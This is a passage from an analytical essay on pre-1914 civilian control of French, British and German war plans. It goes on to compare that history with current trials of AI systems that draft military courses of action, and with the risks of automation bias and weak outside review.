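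Britain and France did better in the Mediterranean, although they had no alliance. When Italy and Austria-Hungary began building modern battleships, the British Admiralty wanted to withdraw all its large warships to the North Sea. The Foreign and Colonial Offices objected that this would damage British prestige, especially in Egypt, and the army said it could not provide the larger garrisons this would require. The government agreed to keep a force of battle cruisers in the Mediterranean. France concentrated its fleet in the western Mediterranean, where it had to protect an army corps coming home from Algeria, and the two countries divided responsibility for the sea. The objections of other departments thus changed a naval plan before the war.

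### Joffre's request to enter Belgium

France offers the closest comparison, because its chief of staff also wanted to march into Belgium. Joffre, appointed in 1911, thought the Germans would probably come that way and hoped to get there first. In January 1912, according to Mental Floss (2012), he asked the Superior Council of National Defence, the highest committee of French ministers and soldiers, for permission to enter Belgium as soon as Germany attacked France. Premier Joseph Caillaux's government refused and said the army could enter only after the Germans had done so.

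Caillaux fell from power that month, and Joffre tried again with his successor, Raymond Poincaré. Papers Past's *Marshal Joffre's Memoirs*, a newspaper summary from 1932, describes a secret meeting at the Foreign Ministry on 21 February 1912 between Joffre, Poincaré and the ministers of war and the navy. Joffre said that natural barriers would limit any attack on the Franco-German frontier, but that in Belgium the French could go round the German fortifications and make better use of the British. The British planned to have 125,000 men in action by the fifteenth day after French mobilisation. The two service ministers agreed with Joffre about the military advantages.

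Poincaré objected that invading Belgium would cause trouble with the rest of Europe and with the Belgians. France might also lose British support, since the danger of a German invasion of Belgium had led to the military agreements with Britain. He insisted that French troops could enter Belgium only in response to a positive threat of German invasion, and left Joffre to plan within that political condition. Jagow raised the same objection about Britain with Moltke a year later, but instead of setting a condition, he asked whether the army could do without Belgium and accepted the answer.

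Joffre did not regard the matter as closed, because nobody had defined a positive threat. Mental Floss' *The Belgian Question* (2012) also says that Poincaré left the question ambiguous. On 27 November 1912 Henry Wilson, the British director of military operations, told the French General Staff, with Grey's consent, that the Belgians would fight on Germany's side if France invaded first, and that Britain might then have to insist on Belgian neutrality. Joffre wrote that this obliged him to give up the idea for good. He believed that Poincaré had asked the British to consider the question, so the premier may have prompted the warning.

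French civilian control was still incomplete. Plan XVII, which the government accepted in April 1913, placed troops where they could move into southern Belgium, and Joffre did not tell the government how much he wanted to use that route. Moltke could have withheld the attack on Liège from a German council in the same way. Joffre also wrote his account after France had gained greatly in the war from respecting Belgian neutrality, so he may have exaggerated how readily he obeyed. But his army did not enter Belgium in August 1914 before the Germans did, which supports his claim that he obeyed.

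Poincaré had an easier task than a German chancellor would have had. Joffre lost his preferred battlefield but could still attack in Lorraine, whereas Moltke insisted that he could not defeat France in time without going through Belgium. A German civilian who set the same condition would have been asking the army to give up the idea of a quick victory in the west. A chancellor could have asked for that in 1912, when Germany still had an eastern plan.

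### The Committee of Imperial Defence

Britain, unlike Germany, had a standing joint council, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Prime Minister Arthur Balfour created in 1902. It consisted of the prime minister and anyone he chose to summon, with a small secretariat. In July 1912 H. H. Asquith, then prime minister, told the House of Commons that the committee only gave advice, while the cabinet decided policy and the War Office and the Admiralty ran their own services (Hansard 1912). He said he was careful not to interfere with the "autonomy of the great Departments".

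These limits mattered at a meeting on 23 August 1911, during the Franco-German crisis over Morocco. In the morning Henry Wilson explained how six British divisions could help the French. After lunch the First Sea Lord, Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson, proposed to blockade the German North Sea coast and land troops on it, to force Germany to keep soldiers at home. Defence-in-Depth's *British Grand Strategy in 1914* (2015) quotes Asquith calling the admiral's plan "puerile" and "wholly impracticable". The navy had not asked the War Office whether such landings were feasible, although it would have needed the army to carry them out.

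Seligmann disputes the view of many historians that the government chose the army's strategy that day. The Admiralty had to guarantee safe passage for any troops sent to France, but ministers made no decision on national strategy, and both services went on with their own plans. Defence-in-Depth argues that ministers hesitated because they disliked the consequences of both options, and that better advice would not have helped. Ministers hesitated again in August 1914 before sending the army to France.

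Even so, British ministers learned three years before the war what their generals and admirals intended to do and that the two plans did not fit together, whereas Bethmann seems to have learned of the Liège attack on the day before mobilisation. The British meeting also led to Churchill being asked to create a naval war staff at the Admiralty to produce more realistic plans.

The committee was more successful at administration. One of its sub-committees, made up of senior officials from different departments, compiled a War Book that set out what each department had to do when war began. The departments drafted the proclamations, letters and telegrams in advance. A German war book could have prevented much of the confusion in Berlin over the declaration of war on Russia without changing any policy. Asquith put the committee's yearly cost at little more than £5,000, so expense is probably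 not why Germany had nothing similar.

### Bismarck's refusals

Bismarck rejected the generals' calls for preventive war in 1875 and 1887 without a council. In 1887 he also signed the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, as part of his effort to avoid a two-front war. Wilhelm declined to renew the treaty in 1890, the year Bismarck left office, and by 1892 France and Russia were allies. Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross write in their introduction that Schlieffen soon realised the government was not even considering new alliances, and that he therefore had to look for a military solution. Civilian decisions had helped to create the two-front problem that the march through Belgium was meant to solve.

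Bismarck and Bethmann both governed under the constitution of 1871, so it cannot by itself explain why later chancellors deferred to the General Staff. Bismarck had more authority than any of his successors because he had a long record of success and Emperor Wilhelm I usually followed his advice. But personal authority is an unreliable safeguard because it ends when the man leaves office.

Bismarck's example is also weaker evidence about the war plan than it first appears. In 1875 and 1887 he refused to start a war, which was a political decision and plainly a chancellor's business. Later civilians refused to start a war too, as Jagow did when he turned down Moltke's suggestion in the spring of 1914. But they did not tell the General Staff to remove anything from a deployment plan, and Bismarck's refusals do not show that he did either.

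### Whether a council would only have ratified the plan

A council would probably have approved the Schlieffen–Moltke plan. The emperor would have appointed its members and probably presided. Moltke would have supplied the military estimates, and no other office could have checked them. If Snyder is right that the General Staff rigged its 1912 war game, the council would have been given the result as evidence that Germany could not fight in the east first. The British meeting of 1911 also suggests that ministers may be most impressed by the officer who presents his plan best.

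Austria-Hungary is an even better example, because its monarchy resembled Germany's and it did have a joint council, the Common Council of Ministers, which was the highest body for coordinating policy. In a crisis the war minister and the chief of the General Staff told the council about parts of the initial deployment, but Kronenbitter finds no evidence that the ministers controlled the preparations for war. The emperor, Franz Joseph, disapproved of closer links between the civilian and military sides of government. Only the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, showed some intention of examining the war plans critically, in 1913–14. In July 1914 the council discussed war with Serbia and favoured an ultimatum.

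Ritter blamed the political leaders more than Schlieffen for the plan of 1905, because they had accepted it without thoroughly discussing its political consequences. A joint council could have given them an occasion for that discussion, but the ministers would also have had to believe they were entitled to discuss the subject. If men as deferential to the soldiers as Holstein and Bethmann had sat on a council, they would probably have let Moltke explain the plan and then accepted it.

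On the other hand, a regular meeting makes some questions harder to avoid. Jagow acted alone both in objecting to the march through Belgium and in giving way. In a council, he might have found support from Tirpitz, who had reason to keep Britain out and had asked in December 1912 for another year and a half before any war. Pohl would have had to report that the fleet could not defeat a distant blockade. Moltke might still have prevailed, but he would have had to answer the Foreign Office and the navy together, in front of Bethmann.

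The lack of a joint council therefore seems less important than the belief that strategy was the soldiers' business. Poincaré restrained Joffre at a meeting with two other ministers, and Bethmann could have invited Moltke, Jagow and Pohl to a similar meeting without changing the constitution. He could not have given Moltke orders, but he could have taken any disagreement to the emperor, and in early 1913 he had some leverage because the General Staff wanted his army bill.

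A council would have had its best chance of changing German war plans in April 1913, when the General Staff stopped updating the Great Eastern Deployment. Moltke could have kept that plan ready without giving up the western campaign or admitting that the campaign was a mistake. To drop the eastern plan, he would have had to explain to Jagow and the other members why Germany should no longer be able to fight Russia without first attacking France.

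## What the case suggests about operational plans written by AI

The German General Staff needed about a year to prepare a deployment, and no other office could check its work. Software can now draft parts of an operational plan in seconds. Armed forces are testing whether AI can produce courses of action, the worked-out options a staff gives a commander to choose from. The AI being tested includes large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write and answer questions. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

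### What the systems have done in tests

COA-GPT, which two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory built on OpenAI's GPT-4, is the experimental system that military writers discuss most. An officer enters the mission, the terrain and the positions of both sides, and the developers supply excerpts from army doctrine (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024, *COA-GPT*). The model returns several plans, each with a short explanation and one order for every friendly unit. The officer picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language, which takes a few minutes.

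Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which sixteen units had to cross a river, destroy the defenders and seize an objective. Each version of the system wrote five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent below a human expert. The system also lost more of its units than the other methods did, possibly because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human could change orders throughout. The game's software controlled the enemy, which held fixed positions and flew a set patrol. The human feedback was the same two instructions each time, one of which told the system where to send most of its force, so the improved scores came partly from the developers' tactics.

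The US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own staff in a series of trials called DASH. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the tools in DASH-2 produced ten plans for an air strike in about eight seconds, while human staff took sixteen minutes to produce three. Some of the tools' plans would not have worked. A general on the programme said that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. He also pointed out that the companies had only two weeks to build their tools. His assessment was more cautious than the title of the official US Air Force account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

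DASH-3, held in September 2025, gave better results. Six companies' tools competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as protecting a drifting warship. By the US Air Force's own assessment, published in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the human plans, which took about nineteen minutes to write. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, said that the problems were deliberately unfamiliar to the participants, who worked under pressure with substitute data because the real data are classified. He added that the company with the best tool had reformatted the entire briefing package for its software, that none of the six tools was ready for use, and that writing courses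 of action is one of thirteen steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) make much larger claims in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*. They say their model drafts whole strategic plans, which a panel of 47 senior officers rated 8.42 out of 10 on average, against 7.89 for plans by human experts. The other AI models in the comparison, GPT-4 and Claude 2, were both released in 2023. Forty-seven senior strategists had also annotated the plans used to train the model. If these were the same people, they were judging work shaped by their own preferences. The forecasting test used decisions taken between 1945 and 2020, but the training texts included histories of the same decades, so the model may have already seen the answers. These figures remain the developers' claims until someone outside the project repeats the tests.

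The US Army War College has published less flattering results. In May 2025 its staff used Donovan, a system sold by Scale AI, in a secret-level war game. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when officers asked for movement times, the system guessed from its data instead of calculating. It also handled geography badly and lost track of earlier exchanges. The contract did not pay for further development, so the faults remained. Such a system would have been useless to the railway section of Moltke's staff. In a game that July, Donovan was running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Much stronger models have appeared since, so its poor arithmetic is weak evidence about current systems. The officers' reactions to its plans are less likely to be out of date.

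### Critics and the comparison with 1914

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Christopher Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes how his team used Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on classified networks to help write a campaign plan. The model kept producing tidy accounts of the command's mission, but each failed in a different place, because the command has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy under different authorities. Denzel argues that data cannot show which objective should come first, so a commander has to choose. A well-organised draft can hide the fact that nobody has chosen, and he has seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. He still thinks the software is useful if planners ask it for several versions and show the commander where each one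 fails.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), the Italian major Vincenzo Gallitelli uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against trusting numerical scores. His historical example is Vietnam, where American units exaggerated the number of enemy dead because their superiors measured progress by body counts.

Two others have made comparisons with the First World War. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, recalls in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that scholars first blamed railways and telegraphs for a war nobody wanted. She replies that people built those arsenals, and that leaders such as Wilhelm II believed they could win with them and underestimated the war's toll. Her view is close to Trachtenberg's and Herwig's in the dispute over timetables. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of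 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, drew a different lesson. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he compared using traditional planning methods against an enemy that uses AI to sending lancers against machine guns. Neither compares the Schlieffen–Moltke plan with plans drafted by software, so the parallels that follow are not theirs.

### The assumption of a quick victory

Moltke's plan depended on a quick victory over France, which he had once doubted was possible. A language model can easily carry such an assumption into a plan, because it works from what its users tell it. In a War College game on 18 July 2025, the first plan produced by the AI software Donovan ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players discovered this half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf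 (2026), who describe the game in *AI Command and Staff*, call their evidence anecdotal. The episode still plausibly shows how a bad assumption survives once people have begun to build on it.

The way developers score plans can also favour optimism. In the COA-GPT test, a plan gained ten points for every unit that advanced over a bridge and lost ten for every unit that went back. Units could be ordered only to advance while attacking anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit, so no plan could include an order for part of the force to wait. These were the rules of a simple game and do not show that language models prefer to attack. But a staff that chose its plans by similar scores could reproduce the cult of the offensive even if no officer argued for it.

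New technology can also make people overconfident. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how American planners have tended to expect too much from new weapons in the short run. Schneider found something similar in war games about a nuclear crisis. Players received a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's nuclear command system and tended to assume it would work, although they were told that its effects were uncertain. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it.

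Software can test an assumption many times with little effort. A simulation could have repeatedly played the French defence that Schlieffen left out of his 1905 exercise, but the result would have depended on who controlled the enemy's side. German officers may have rigged their 1912 war game, and COA-GPT's immobile defenders show that a test can be too easy even when nobody intends it. Using AI to draft plans therefore makes it more likely that an assumption of quick victory will go unexamined, unless people outside the planning staff decide how the enemy behaves.

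### The discarded alternative

Software could help most in avoiding the kind of mistake the General Staff made when it dropped the Great Eastern Deployment, because drafting tools reduce the yearly work of keeping up a second plan. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports an early count in which AI produced thirty times as many options as the human teams. Denzel's planners could try several versions of their plan and drop the weak ones early.

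Faster planning might also have changed the quarrel of 1 August 1914, when nobody in the room could check Moltke's claim that the army could not improvise a move to the east. A planning program with current railway data might have produced a rough eastern timetable that evening, and Wilhelm and Bethmann would then have depended less on Moltke's word. But the existing railways beyond the Vistula and the supplies already in East Prussian depots would still have limited any move east.

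A long list of options may also offer little real choice. A model given Waldersee's premise, that the main force would always attack France, could have produced a hundred deployments, all leading through Belgium. The instructions to COA-GPT require each option to differ significantly from the others, but the people who set the task still decide what the plans must have in common.

In a War College exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason their way to anything without precedent in their data. One exercise with one older model is weak evidence for so general a limit, but it does show that a staff cannot rely on the software to point out what they have all overlooked. The students' final proposal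 was also far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so in this case working through the problem led to a more cautious answer.

### An early step that few people know about

The General Staff kept the attack on Liège secret, and it would have had the same reasons to do so if software had drafted the plan. Machine drafting adds the risk that a plan contains an early, irreversible step that nobody, including the officers who present it, has properly noticed. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which AI handles tactical details and people have more time for strategic choices. A planner in 1914 could have seen the seizure of one fortress as a tactical detail, yet it left diplomats only about three days after mobilisation to negotiate.

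Reviewers may not catch a dangerous order in a plan written by AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It cites earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for military plans, better drafting could make the rare dangerous order harder to spot.

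Their own experiment is more encouraging. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to over-trust the advice than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. But the cadets were identifying a target in a short survey, which is much easier than finding one misplaced order in a long plan. War Room (2026), the War College's online journal, warns that officers faced with too many decisions will bundle them and defer to the software, leaving at best an "illusion of human control".

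A digital plan is also easier to search. COA-GPT writes each order as a separate entry with a unit and a destination, so a simple program could list every order that sends troops across a frontier before a given day. With such a list, Bethmann could have found the Liège attack within minutes. But he would first have needed access to the plan, which Moltke was free to refuse.

### Review from outside the staff

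No civilian had to approve the Schlieffen–Moltke plan, and current trials of AI-written plans do not test for the kind of fault a civilian might have found in it. The Air Force asked whether a plan was viable and tactically valid. A march through Belgium might have passed that test, because its worst consequence, British entry into the war, was political. A staff can give a model political conditions to observe, as Poincaré did with Joffre, but someone has to set those conditions.

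Faster planning may give people outside the military staff less say. Kahn and colleagues write that in the war against Iran the Maven Smart System, an American military platform that combines data and helps find targets, brought senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them. War plans take longer to write than target lists, and a peacetime staff has time to consult other departments. But in a crisis, a staff that can revise its plan every few minutes may not wait for a foreign ministry to comment on each version.

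Outside review could also become easier. Unlike Bethmann, a chancellor today could have his own advisers examine the army's plan with software and ask what other deployments were possible. This would help if the reviewers had their own data, but if they used the staff's figures and the same commercial model, they would probably repeat the staff's mistakes. Wilcox and Pfaff add that officers learn by planning, so taking them out of the work reduces its value. Moltke's officers at least understood why their plan needed Liège and could have explained it to a minister who asked.

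### Knowledge, consent and committed forces

Better disclosure would have helped only partly in 1914, because Bethmann and Jagow knew about the march through Belgium and let the plan stand. Ministers who think strategy is the soldiers' business will probably accept a plan drafted by software just as readily, and officers who trust the software may have less to tell them about the plan's weaknesses. Denzel's proposal that staffs show where each plan fails might have helped Jagow, because Moltke had doubts of his own, but the chancellor would still have had to be willing to act on them.

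The comparison is also limited because a draft course of action does not commit anyone to carrying it out, however quickly a program writes it. The 1914 plan restricted Wilhelm because officers had already distributed the orders, scheduled the trains and assigned brigades to Liège, and because no comparable preparations existed for the east. The drafts at US Forces Japan described the purpose of a headquarters and did not move any troops.

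The danger Wilhelm faced begins when a government buys supplies, negotiates bases and trains units for only one of its options. Groen is right that a slow staff may lose to a faster one. Quick replanning could also make it safer for a government to wait, since it could adjust its plan after a crisis began, but only within the limits of the forces and transport it had already prepared. Keeping a second option usable would still require money and training every year.
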